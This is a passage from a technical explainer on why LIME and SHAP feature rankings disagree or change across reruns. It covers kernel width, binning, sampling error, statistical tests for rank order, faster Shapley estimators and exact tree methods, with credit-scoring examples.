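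With its default settings for tabular data, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is hardly local, because its kernel is so wide. With 16 features, an artificial applicant who shares none of Alice's bins still has a weight of 0.51, compared with 1 for one who shares all of them. The average artificial applicant shares only four.

### How kernel width can reverse a sign

The effect of the kernel is easiest to see with the bins switched off, which the software allows. Take $f(x) = x^3 - x$ and explain its output at $x = 0$. Suppose the perturbed points cover the line evenly and the kernel is a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. The slope of the best-fitting line is

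$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[x f(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]} = \frac{3s^4 - s^2}{s^2} = 3s^2 - 1.$$

The slope is −0.88 with a narrow kernel ($s = 0.2$) and 2 with a wide one ($s = 1$). It changes sign at about $s = 0.58$ because the curve is decreasing near zero but rises over a longer stretch. Each line is the best fit to its own weighted points, so sampling more points won't resolve the disagreement. The user has to decide whether the explanation should describe small or large changes in the input.

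With the default bins, kernel width can't change the coefficient in a one-feature model, because every point outside the bin has the same weight. The same is true of any sum of one-feature functions. When features interact, however, changing the kernel width can flip a coefficient's sign. For $f = x_1x_2 - 0.5x_1$ at $(1,1)$, suppose that any value outside the bin acts as zero. The coefficient of $x_1$ is then $q - 0.5$, where $q$ is the weighted share of points with $x_2$ inside its bin. A very wide kernel gives $q = 0.25$ and a coefficient of −0.25, while a very narrow one gives $q$ close to 1 and a coefficient close to 0.5.

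Garreau and von Luxburg found that one of LIME's coefficients changed sign as they varied the kernel width, when explaining a model trained on wine data. They recommend wide kernels and consider the default satisfactory. Wide kernels avoid the erratic results of very narrow ones, but they average over inputs that look little like the one the user asked about.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the surrogate fits the perturbed points. This is worth doing, but the fit can stay steady even when LIME's scores change. In his study of age bands, Patel found that some groupings changed the scores but hardly changed the surrogate's $R^2$, the share of variation it explains.

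### Why LIME's ranking changes

A narrow kernel can leave very few usable points. The standard effective sample size formula, $(\sum \pi_i)^2 / \sum \pi_i^2$, gives the number of equally weighted points equivalent to a sample with weights $\pi_i$. With 16 features and 5,000 points, this number is about 4,970 at the default width of 3.5, about 2,000 at a width of 1, and only a handful at 0.5.

The default width for images is much narrower, at 0.25. The features are regions of the picture, which LIME hides at random. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) calculate in *GLIME* that, with 20 regions, a picture with half of them hidden has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Only about two random pictures in 100,000 have at most one region hidden. The penalty therefore outweighs the data and pushes every coefficient towards zero, and the ranking of regions depends on the few pictures with enough weight to matter.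 In one example, two seeds gave top regions with a Jaccard similarity (one minus the Jaccard distance) below 0.4, even with 16,384 samples.

Feature selection adds more noise. The lasso first picks the feature most correlated with the model's output, then the one most correlated with what remains unexplained, and so on. When two candidates are nearly tied, a new sample can reverse the choice and alter every later step. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, drawing 1,000 points and selecting five features each time. Only three features appeared in every run, and their order varied.

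The bins cause a different kind of instability, which has nothing to do with random draws. For a linear model, Garreau and von Luxburg show that LIME's score is the model's coefficient times the gap between the average value in the person's own bin and the average of the other bins' averages. Suppose a feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and has a coefficient of 1. With four bins, the bin averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. A person with a value of 0.1 gets

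$$2.5 - \frac{-7.5 - 2.5 + 7.5}{3} = 3.33,$$

and a person with −0.1 gets −3.33. Everyone between 0 and 5 gets exactly the same score. With five bins, both people fall in the middle one and score zero, however large the model's coefficient is. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same cancellation when they ran the software on a ten-feature linear model.

Published results conflict on whether LIME is always less stable than SHAP when rerun. Man and Chan (2020), in *The best way to select features?*, ranked the features of random forests over whole validation sets and found LIME at least as stable for the top places. On one synthetic dataset, LIME put the same feature first in all 100 runs, while SHAP did so in about 80. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026), which uses a different stability index, reports lower scores for LIME than for SHAP throughout. LIME's score on German Credit, the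 source of Alice's case, ranged from 0.64 for one type of boosted trees to 0.79 for a random forest. An analyst should therefore measure stability on the model being explained.

### Fixes and what they cost

The proposed fixes address different causes, so it helps to identify the cause first. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) runs LIME repeatedly on the same input, using credit-risk data, and computes two indices from 0 to 100. The Variables Stability Index measures whether the runs select the same features, and the Coefficients Stability Index measures whether a given feature gets similar coefficients across runs. A low Variables Stability Index suggests that some features were nearly tied for selection. Each repetition requires a full LIME run. The paper warns that both indices can be perfect even when the explanation is far from the model's behaviour. Neither index would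 detect that a person's feature value is just beside a bin boundary.

*OptiLIME* (2020) uses these indices to choose the kernel width that gives the most stable explanation among those whose surrogate fits well enough by $R^2$. Zhou and colleagues object that this doesn't make LIME more stable at any given width. OptiLIME also bases how local the explanation is on stability, although the width can determine a coefficient's sign.

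S-LIME, the method of Zhou and colleagues, keeps the width and chooses the number of points. At each selection step it compares the two leading candidates, whose estimated correlations with the unexplained output are $\hat c_1 > \hat c_2$. It computes

$$z = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,(\hat c_1 - \hat c_2)}{\sqrt{2}\,\hat\sigma},$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the estimated variance, per point, of the difference. The factor of $\sqrt 2$ is there because the rerun would be noisy as well. If $z$ exceeds the critical value $z_\alpha$, the choice stands. Otherwise the method starts again with about $n(z_\alpha/z)^2$ points. For example, with 1,000 points, $z = 0.5$ and a critical value of 1.645, it would ask for about 10,800.

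The table gives the average Jaccard similarity between 20 repeated runs. The sepsis model was a neural network whose 600 inputs were 25 measurements at each of 24 time points.

| Case | Top 1, LIME | Top 1, S-LIME | Top 5, LIME | Top 5, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.61 | 1.0 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis, first patient | 0.37 | 1.0 | 0.26 | 1.0 |
| Sepsis, second patient | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

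These are large improvements, but LIME had 1,000 points per run, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the cancer case and 100,000 for the sepsis cases. Plain LIME with as many points might have done nearly as well. S-LIME adds a way to tell how many points are needed. It needs a cap on that number because two exactly tied features would otherwise keep it sampling forever. It also tests only the top two candidates at each step. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) includes an adjusted version of S-LIME among its methods for verifying ranks.

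*DLIME* (2019) removes the random draws. It clusters the training rows, finds the cluster most common among the input's nearest neighbours, and fits the linear model to the real rows in that cluster. Reruns then give identical answers, as they also do with a fixed random seed, but neither method ensures that the answer is correct. Zhou and colleagues point out that DLIME also needs the training data and enough rows near the input. The user also has to choose the number of clusters.

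*BayLIME* (2020) combines the perturbed points with prior beliefs about the coefficients, partly to help when the user can use only a few points. Bayesian regression estimates each coefficient from both the prior and the data, and the prior has more influence when data are scarce. Reruns with few points may therefore agree mainly because they share a prior. That agreement is reasonable if the prior is based on real knowledge, but anyone reading the ranking needs to see the prior.

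GLIME changes the sampling distribution. Plain LIME draws pictures uniformly and then gives nearly all of them negligible weight. One version of GLIME draws each picture with probability proportional to that weight, so all samples count equally. Each region stays visible with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, where $\sigma$ is the kernel width. Tan and colleagues prove that the scores have the same limit as LIME's. Their bound on the samples needed is far smaller, growing as $d^5$, while their bound for LIME includes a factor of $2^{8d}$. Both bounds give a sufficient number of samples, so they don't prove that LIME needs that many.

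In tests on 100 photographs, LIME's Jaccard similarity across seeds was only about 0.4 at the default width of 0.25, even with over 2,000 samples, while GLIME gave stable explanations with 200 to 400. GLIME's stability at this width may be an artifact of how the software breaks ties. Its sampling formula hides at least one of 20 regions in only about two of every million samples. If the experiment used this formula as written, a few hundred samples would almost always be copies of the untouched picture, and a regression on identical rows gives every region the same coefficient. The top 20 would then be stable only because the software breaks ties the same way each time. Better evidence for GLIME is that it also needed fewer samples than LIME at wider kernels. GLIME offers little benefit for tabular data at the default width used there, because LIME's sample weights are already nearly equal.

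Much of the work on LIME has gone into replacing the linear surrogate, as *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) notes. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), for instance, samples from a small ball around the input and fits a bent line instead of a straight one. Its error was lower than LIME's on every dataset and classifier tested, and varied less. But a bent line has no single slope, so a user who wants a ranking needs a rule for combining its slopes into one score per feature.

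How the points are drawn may matter more. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) compared LIME's own sampling with joint resampling, which preserves the relationships between features, for 250 predictions on US census data. The top feature changed in 90% of cases. An anomaly detector flagged 36% of LIME's points as unusual, against 4% of the jointly resampled points and 10% of held-out real rows. The two samplers also differ in how widely they spread the points, so the experiment doesn't isolate a cause. Shuffling every feature, which breaks the relationships between them, moved the coefficients by only 0.06 on average, compared with 0.25 for LIME's own sampling, so broken correlations are probably not the main reason for the difference.

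### Why LIME and SHAP differ even without noise

Like LIME, KernelSHAP gets its scores by fitting a weighted linear model. Garreau and von Luxburg name two differences: KernelSHAP uses no bins, and it weights subsets differently. For a subset $S$ of the $d$ features, its weight is

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

Kernel SHAP's weight is infinite for the empty and full feature sets, which forces the scores to add up to the difference between the model's outputs for those two sets. For the other subsets, the weight is high when they are very small or very large and low in between.

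LIME's kernel amounts to keeping each feature independently with a fixed probability $q$. A wide kernel on simple on–off features gives $q = 0.5$, and the scores are then Banzhaf values. As the kernel narrows, $q$ approaches 1 and the scores approach leave-one-out. In the tabular version, a random bin matches only a quarter of the time, so $q$ is about 0.28 with four features at the default width. The Shapley value is the average of these scores over every $q$ from 0 to 1, because

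$$\int_0^1 q^{|S|}(1-q)^{d-|S|-1}\,dq = \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}.$$

In the earlier example $f = x_1x_2x_3 + 0.3x_4$, each of the first three features scores $q^2$ and $x_4$ always scores 0.3. (For the tabular row, assume again that values outside the bin act as zero.)

| Method | $q$ | Score of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ (each) | Score of $x_4$ | Place of $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, tabular default | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.3 | first |
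| LIME, on–off features, wide kernel | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.3 | first |
| LIME, on–off features, narrow kernel | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.3 | last |
| SHAP | all values equally | 0.33 | 0.3 | last |

All four rows are exact, so sampling noise doesn't cause the disagreement. At its default settings, tabular LIME mostly uses inputs with about three-quarters of the features replaced, so features that matter only in combination tend to score low.

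LIME's bins can make it disagree with SHAP even when the features don't interact. Suppose $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ is explained at $(0.1, 4.9)$, with both features spread evenly from −10 to 10. SHAP multiplies each coefficient by the feature's distance from its average, which gives 0.2 and 4.9. LIME puts both values in the bin from 0 to 5 and gives 6.67 and 3.33, which reverses the order. Switching off the bins doesn't fix this by itself, because LIME then returns the slopes, 2 and 1. Each slope must be multiplied by the feature's distance from its background average before it can be compared with a SHAP score.

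### How often methods disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such tools. Twenty-two said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the raw scores of different methods. They looked at the top features, their order and their signs, so Krishna and colleagues defined six measures:

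- feature agreement, the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common
- rank agreement, the share that are also in the same position
- sign agreement, the share in common that also have the same sign
- signed rank agreement, which requires the same position and sign
- rank correlation, which is Spearman correlation over a chosen set of features
- pairwise rank agreement, the share of pairs in that set that both explanations put in the same order

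They applied these to LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on the model's gradients. They used two tabular datasets, German Credit and COMPAS, as well as a set of news articles and a set of images. COMPAS has seven features for 4,937 criminal defendants. They increased the number of samples until the scores stopped changing much, and for COMPAS they covered all 128 subsets of the features, so sampling noise explains little of what they found.

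For a neural network on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, perhaps because its 20 features give the methods more ways to differ. On news articles, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and 95% of their top features in common. This is probably because both hide and show the same image regions, whereas on tabular data only LIME bins feature values.

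*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a more recent credit-risk study, found the same pattern in rankings averaged over 100 cases. LIME and SHAP shared eight of their top ten features but differed on the order. LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When one of the two explanations came from KernelSHAP, participants chose it 67% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation matched intuition better. Matching intuition is a poor reason, because people often want an explanation to find out whether the model is doing something unexpected. The paper's most quoted figure is that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule for resolving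 disagreements or no idea how to resolve them. This represents 12 of the 14 participants who reported meeting disagreements in their own work.

Some of these disagreements shouldn't worry anyone. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a disagreement is informative only if the methods use the same coalition values, baseline and perturbations. A gradient method and KernelSHAP compute different quantities, so we have no reason to expect them to match.

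*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) tries to resolve disagreements between explainers by making agreement a goal of the model's training, which lets developers control how much the explainers disagree. This changes the model, so it doesn't help with one that is already trained. Two methods can also agree and both be wrong. *Regional Explanations* (2026) gives an example of a model, made of separate pieces, for which both LIME and local Shapley values have trouble finding the features that matter locally.

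*A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability* (Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) instead compares both rankings with direct tests on the model. A feature's necessity score is the share of changes to that feature alone that alter the predicted class. Its sufficiency score is the share of cases in the other class that switch class when given the feature's value. On data about oil and gas prospects, features that LIME or SHAP ranked higher did not always have higher scores. The scores are easy to interpret, but the tests change one feature at a time, so they can create impossible inputs and miss features that matter only together.

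### What to do when the two rankings differ

The first step is to check that SHAP and LIME explain the same model output using the same features. One may explain the probability of default and the other the log-odds, or one may treat each category of a feature as a separate entry. Both should also draw their replacement values from the same data.

The next step is to rerun each method with several seeds. If LIME's results vary between seeds as much as they differ from SHAP's, LIME needs more sampled points, and S-LIME can choose how many. Turning off LIME's feature selection and reporting all the coefficients will show whether the features the two methods disagree on were nearly tied.

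If the difference remains, the next step is to run LIME with five bins and with none, converting the slopes as described above. If the disagreement disappears, the bins caused it, and there is little reason to prefer the binned ranking. The step after that is to vary the kernel width. If the order changes with the width, features probably interact, and the two methods are correctly measuring different things.

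The choice then depends on the use. SHAP is better for dividing a prediction among features, because its scores add up to the right total. LIME without bins and with a narrow kernel is better for estimating the effect of small changes to a numerical input, as long as enough points carry weight. If Alice wants to know whether a smaller loan would help, running the model again with a smaller loan is better than relying on either ranking.

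Averaging the two rankings is a bad idea because the result measures neither what SHAP measures nor what LIME measures. Choosing the ranking that looks more plausible is also a bad idea. An analyst who can't justify one method by the purpose of the explanation should report both rankings and name the features they rank differently.

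## Drawing enough samples to settle the order

If SHAP's top features change when only the random seed changes, the usual remedy is to draw more samples. The number needed depends mostly on how close the competing scores are, and a short trial run is enough to estimate it roughly.

### How software estimates Shapley values

An exact calculation needs all $2^d$ coalition values, one for each subset of the $d$ features, so each extra feature doubles the work. With 12 features, computing all 4,096 values is usually better than sampling, but with 30 there are more than a billion.

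The simplest estimate relies on the fact that a Shapley value is an average over orders. Put the features in a random order, let $S$ be the set that comes before feature $i$, and record how much adding $i$ changes the coalition value. That is one draw, and the estimate is the average of $n$ draws:

$$\hat\phi_i = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n \big[v(S_k\cup\{i\}) - v(S_k)\big]$$

Shapley Sampling makes separate draws for each feature, and each draw takes two coalition values. Permutation sampling adds all the features in one random order and records the change after each addition, so it gets one draw for every feature from $d+1$ coalition values instead of $2d$. Both methods are unbiased, meaning their errors average out to zero over many runs.

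KernelSHAP uses every coalition value to estimate every score. It samples subsets and looks for the scores that best add up to the sampled values:

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{S}\pi(S)\Big(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i}\phi_i=v(D)-v(\emptyset)$$

Here $\pi(S)$ is the KernelSHAP weight from the comparison with LIME. If the sum includes every subset, the solution is exactly the Shapley values. If it includes only a sample of subsets, the solution is an estimate of the Shapley values with negligible bias.

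### Why near-ties are expensive

The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of sampled points. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) gives the rule of thumb that a relative error of 10% requires about 100 points and an error of 1% requires about 10,000.

A few draws will identify a feature that is far ahead of the rest. Separating two close features takes many more, because the error has to be small compared with the gap between them. Suppose single draws for features $i$ and $j$ have variances $\sigma_i^2$ and $\sigma_j^2$. Goldwasser and Hooker estimate the number of draws that each feature needs as

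$$n = \left(\frac{z}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\right)^2\big(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2\big),$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level. For example, with a gap of 0.02 and variances of 0.04,

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.02}\right)^2 \times 0.08 \approx 768.3,$$

so each feature needs 769 draws. Half the gap needs four times as many, or 3,074. A gap of 0.002 needs about 77,000.

These figures are too low for planning. If the true gap is exactly 0.02, the estimate will fall below 0.02 about half the time, and the test will fail. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest adding a small buffer, such as 10%, but that raises the chance of success only to about 54%. Reaching a 90% chance takes about 2,100 draws per feature.

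The feature whose draws vary more should get more of them. Goldwasser and Hooker give a version of the formula that divides the draws in proportion to the variances, but they leave the best division as an open problem. The standard answer in statistics is to divide them in proportion to the standard deviations. With variances of 0.04 and 0.01 and a gap of 0.02, the standard method takes about 865 draws in total, while dividing them equally or in proportion to the variances takes about 960.

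### Testing whether the top places are right

After estimating the scores, one can test whether the top-ranked feature belongs in first place. The null hypothesis is that at least one other feature has a true score as high as the top-ranked feature's. An ordinary test would reject this hypothesis too often, because chance has probably raised the estimated score of a feature that comes first in a noisy ranking. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore use a selective p-value, which accounts for the feature being chosen for testing because it came first.

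Let $x_1$ be the leader's estimated score and $x_j$ a rival's, with standard errors $s_1$ and $s_j$. The p-value for this pair is

$$p_{1j}=\frac{1-\Phi\big((x_1-\bar\mu)/\bar\sigma\big)}{1-\Phi\big((\bar\eta-\bar\mu)/\bar\sigma\big)},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and

$$\bar\mu=\frac{s_j^2x_1+s_1^2x_j}{s_1^2+s_j^2},\qquad \bar\sigma=\frac{s_1^2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_j^2}},\qquad \bar\eta=\max\Big(\bar\mu,\ \max_{k\ne 1,j}x_k\Big).$$

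If the two true scores are equal, $\bar\mu$ is the best estimate of their common value. The numerator is then the chance that the leading feature would score at least $x_1$, and the denominator is the chance that it would come first. Their ratio is the chance that the feature would score at least $x_1$ given that it came first.

Suppose the top two scores are 0.12 and 0.10, no third score is close, and single draws again have a variance of 0.04. The p-value is 0.48 after 100 draws per feature and 0.05 after 769.

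The leader has to beat every rival, so its overall p-value is the largest of the pairwise ones. This also means that the test needs no correction for the number of rivals. Two procedures build on it:

- To verify an order, test the first feature against all lower ones, then the second against all below it, and so on. Stop at the first failure. The output is the number of top places that are correct, with an error rate of at most $\alpha$.
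- To verify a set, fix $K$ in advance and test each of the top $K$ features against each feature outside the top $K$. The order within the set does not matter.

A lender that sends out three reasons in no particular order only needs to verify which three features rank highest, and that check can succeed even when the first two are nearly tied.

### Sampling until the order is clear

Adding samples and rerunning the test until it passes is invalid, because each extra test is another chance for noise to produce a false pass. If two features are exactly tied, testing at the 5% level ten times at regular intervals will wrongly rank one above the other about 19% of the time.

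Goldwasser and Hooker propose two algorithms to deal with this. StableSHAP, which uses Shapley Sampling, starts with a modest number of draws per feature. If a pair fails the test, it throws away both features' draws, computes a new sample size from the formula above and redraws both. The other features keep their draws. For one person in US census data, marital status was so far ahead that it never needed more than its first 100 draws.

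SPRT-SHAP keeps all its data and uses KernelSHAP, for which discarding one feature's samples would mean discarding every feature's. It replaces the p-value with a sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. After each batch, it computes how much more probable the data are if the leading feature is ahead by the observed gap than if the two features are tied. It settles the order when this ratio reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, where $\beta$ is the accepted rate of missed differences. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the threshold is 8.

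Neither algorithm fully solves the problem of repeated testing. Fresh data make StableSHAP's tests independent, but the chances of error still accumulate. With $\alpha = 0.1$, three rounds on an exactly tied pair would produce a false winner 27% of the time. Wald's guarantee assumes that the gap is fixed in advance, but SPRT-SHAP plugs in the gap it observes. If no third score is close, its ratio passes 8 whenever the gap exceeds about 2.35 standard errors, no matter how many times the algorithm has already checked. The observed gap between two tied features would eventually exceed that threshold by chance. Both algorithms cap the number of samples, which limits the risk.

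Goldwasser and Hooker trained neural networks on five datasets and explained 30 inputs from each dataset, 50 times each. They treated the most common ranking for each input as correct. When they applied the tests to finished explanations, the error rate stayed below the chosen level even on the worst input: 4% at the 5% level, 8% at the 10% level and 12% at the 20% level. StableSHAP's worst error rates equalled the limit at the 10% and 20% levels. SPRT-SHAP's never exceeded 8%, but the method was so conservative that in nine out of ten settings it never verified the order of a top five.

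A run that verified nothing counted as error-free, so the number of places verified in the ranking also matters. For more than a quarter of the inputs in German Credit, tests at the 5% level could not verify even the top feature. Relaxing the level to 20% raised the median number of verified places only from one to two. So for many loan applicants, an ordinary SHAP run does not establish the main reason for the model's output.

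The tests also assume that the estimated scores are normally distributed and independent of each other. Chen, Tang and Allen (2025) argue in *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking* that this is rarely true. KernelSHAP violates independence because it estimates all the scores from the same subsets and forces them to add up to a fixed total. The effect is probably small. If the errors are otherwise alike, the fixed total gives any two of them a correlation of $-1/(d-1)$, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features that is about −0.05, so the test understates the variance of the difference between two scores by about 5%. Particular pairs could be more strongly correlated.

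Chen, Tang and Allen's alternative, RAMPART, refits the model on many small random selections of rows and features, and drops the lower-ranked half of the features after each round. It suits a geneticist who wants to know which genes to study, but not a lender who has to explain one particular model's decision, because each refit produces a different model.

*Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (2025) proposes evaluating features on related subsets, which correlates their draws so that part of the noise cancels in the comparison. If the draws for the two features in the earlier example had a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference would fall from 0.08 to 0.04, and the number of draws needed from 769 to 385. The paper also found that the methods that best estimate all the scores are not necessarily the best at finding the top $k$.

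### Getting more from each coalition value

The easiest improvement is paired sampling. Whenever the software samples a subset, it also samples the complement, which contains all the other features.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why pairing each subset with its complement works so well. Any set of coalition values can be split into an even part, which is the same for a subset and its complement, and an odd part, which has the opposite sign. The even part has no effect on Shapley values, because the change in it from adding feature $i$ in any order of the features is exactly minus the change in the reversed order, so the two cancel. Pairing removes the even part from the regression.

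*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) proves that KernelSHAP with paired sampling gives the same scores as a regression that also includes a term for every pair of features. Sampling error therefore comes only from interactions among three or more features.

Another improvement is to change which subsets the software samples. With 16 features, KernelSHAP is about 4.3 times as likely to draw a subset of size 1 as a subset of size 8. Leverage SHAP, introduced in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024), makes all sizes equally likely. A leverage score measures how much one row of data can influence a regression, and the paper shows that in KernelSHAP's regression it depends only on the subset's size. For an unbiased variant of KernelSHAP, *Adalina* (2026) derives an optimum halfway between these two schemes, making size 1 about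 twice as likely as size 8.

Musco and Witter prove that a number of coalition values on the order of $d\log d + d/\epsilon$ is enough to guarantee, with high probability, that

$$\lVert\tilde\phi-\phi\rVert^2 \le \epsilon\,\gamma\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2.$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ are the estimated scores, $\epsilon$ is the chosen tolerance and $\gamma$ measures how badly a plain sum of scores fits the coalition values. The value of $\gamma$ is zero for a model without interactions and grows as interactions become stronger. The bound is a big improvement on $2^d$, but it limits the total error and does not guarantee the correct order. If the only non-zero scores are 0.12 and 0.10, a bound of 1% still allows estimates of 0.109 and 0.111, which reverse their order.

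In tests on eight datasets, Leverage SHAP's squared error was about half that of the optimised KernelSHAP in the standard SHAP library. Squared error is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so switching to Leverage SHAP reduces it about as much as doubling the samples would. The library's older improvements to basic KernelSHAP, pairing subsets and avoiding repeats, make a bigger difference. On the census data, with ten coalition values per feature, the median relative squared error was 0.041 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.0049 for the library's version and 0.0010 for Leverage SHAP.

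Newer estimators fit a more flexible model to the coalition values. RegressionMSR fits boosted trees, then corrects for what the trees miss. OddSHAP uses boosted trees only to find the important interactions in the odd part, then fits a regression with those terms. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, who developed OddSHAP, compared 11 estimators on eight problems, with roughly 100 coalition values per feature. The table shows how many times lower the average squared error was than with permutation sampling.

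| Estimator | Cancer (30 features) | NHANES health survey (79) | Crime (101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage SHAP | 3.4 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.4 | 15 | 4.8 |
| OddSHAP | 26 | 60 | 21 |

Permutation sampling would need about 60 times as many samples to match OddSHAP on the health survey. OddSHAP had the best average rank across the eight problems, though other methods beat it on four of them. Its advantage also depends on a fairly large budget. The *PolySHAP* paper warns that RegressionMSR has a built-in advantage on benchmarks where the model being explained is itself made of trees, and OddSHAP may share some of that advantage.

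With a moderate number of features, it also helps to avoid drawing the same subset twice. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) adapts KernelSHAP to do this and estimates how uncertain each score is. Ordinary variance formulas assume independent draws, so they don't account for the true variance falling to zero once the sample includes every subset.

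### Noise from the background rows

All these estimators take the coalition values as given. With marginal removal, each coalition value is an average over background rows, so a small background sample can put the wrong feature first even if the software uses every subset of features.

For $f = x_1 + x_2$ at $(0.55, 0.50)$, with independent features that have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the true scores are 0.55 and 0.50. A sample of 100 rows gives each feature's average a standard error of 0.1, so the estimated gap between the scores has a standard error of 0.14, while the true gap is only 0.05. The wrong feature ranks first in about 36% of such samples. With 10,000 rows, that happens in about one in 5,000 samples.

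Using 10,000 rows takes 100 times as much computation, so Baniecki and colleagues choose a small number of rows more carefully. Their method, compress then explain, uses an algorithm called kernel thinning to pick rows that together resemble the full dataset, meaning that the average of any smooth function over the chosen rows should be close to its average over all rows. The largest remaining difference between these averages is called the maximum mean discrepancy. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the error in a coalition value is at most this discrepancy times a bound on the model's output.

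Across five datasets, compression lowered the average error of SHAP scores and a related measure of global importance by 20% to 45%. It also made the list of the top five features more accurate. Random sampling often needed two to three times as many rows to do as well. Compressing 20,000 rows to 128 took less than a second, so there is little reason to skip it. Hwang and colleagues, however, still found changes in rank with compressed backgrounds. Replacing the data with cluster centres is less reliable and often gave larger errors in these tests.

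### Exact scores for tree models

Sampling is unnecessary for decision trees, because a tree's output is a sum over its leaves and each leaf depends only on the features along the path to it.

Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, give an example with a patient aged 35 with a sugar level of 60 and a baseline patient aged 60 with a sugar level of 80. One leaf has the value 4 and requires an age below 55 and a sugar level of at least 75. The path also tests cholesterol, but both patients pass that test. The combined input therefore reaches the leaf only when age comes from the patient and sugar from the baseline. If the patient's age replaces the baseline's first, it adds 4, and replacing sugar then subtracts 4. If sugar is replaced first, neither replacement changes anything. Averaging the two orders gives the leaf's contribution, 2 to age's Shapley value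 and −2 to sugar's, without listing the subsets of other features.

Their program, WOODELF, does this for every leaf and groups background rows that follow the same pattern. It explained 3 million predictions against 5 million background rows, with 127 features, in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor. The fastest previous method on any hardware took 44 minutes. Anyone explaining a tree model can therefore use all the training rows as background, which removes both kinds of sampling noise.

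Attributions in the more common path-dependent setting are also exact. The original algorithm, TreeSHAP, takes time proportional to the number of leaves times the square of the depth. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) describes a successor, Linear TreeShap, whose time is proportional to the depth rather than its square, but Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, report that it is numerically unstable.

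Their own method computes the average over $q$ described in the comparison with LIME, where $q$ is the probability of keeping each feature. For a tree, the score being averaged is a polynomial in $q$, and eight well-chosen values of $q$ give the average to within rounding error. The method ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on 12 models, and it has replaced TreeSHAP in XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees.

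Exact methods also exist for a few other kinds of model, including linear models, Gaussian processes and graph neural networks (*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, 2026).

### What more samples cannot fix

If two features play identical roles in the model and the data, their true scores are equal and no number of draws will separate them, so it helps to decide beforehand how large a gap would matter. If a difference of less than 0.005 in the predicted probability of default is unimportant, the formula gives about 12,300 draws per feature for the earlier variances. Features that the test still can't separate after that many draws should share a place in the ranking.

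More samples also can't correct a poor choice of what to estimate. When moving the baseline reverses a ranking, as it did for $f = 2x_1 + x_2$, a rank test would confirm whichever order the chosen baseline produces with complete confidence. Drawing more subsets with the same 100 background rows only makes the ranking more precise relative to those rows.

Exact algorithms have the same limitation. Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge that path-dependent SHAP can give different explanations for two trees that make identical predictions, because its values depend on how the splits are arranged.

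## Rerunning the explanation and measuring how much it changes

Goldwasser and Hooker's tests use the variation within a single run to assess a ranking, and they rely on assumptions about how the errors are distributed. Rerunning the whole explanation requires no such assumptions and can also reveal noise from the background rows. Hwang and colleagues, whose study includes the case of Alice, built an audit based on such reruns.

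### Changing one seed at a time

Let $\phi(x; s_m, s_e)$ be the scores for input $x$, where the seed $s_m$ controls the training and selection of the model and the seed $s_e$ controls the explainer. If both seeds change at once, nobody can tell which of them caused a difference. The audit therefore has two parts:

1. Train the model once. Explain the same applicants several times, with a fresh random sample of background rows each time.
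2. Fix the explainer's seed. Retrain the model several times and explain the same applicants with each version.

More background rows or feature subsets can reduce disagreement in the first part. Disagreement in the second part comes from the models, so no explainer setting will remove it.

Everything else has to stay fixed, including the rows being explained. In an experiment from *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), the order of 23% of feature pairs was unstable across 50 training seeds with one fixed test set. When each seed also had its own test set, the order of 37% of pairs was unstable.

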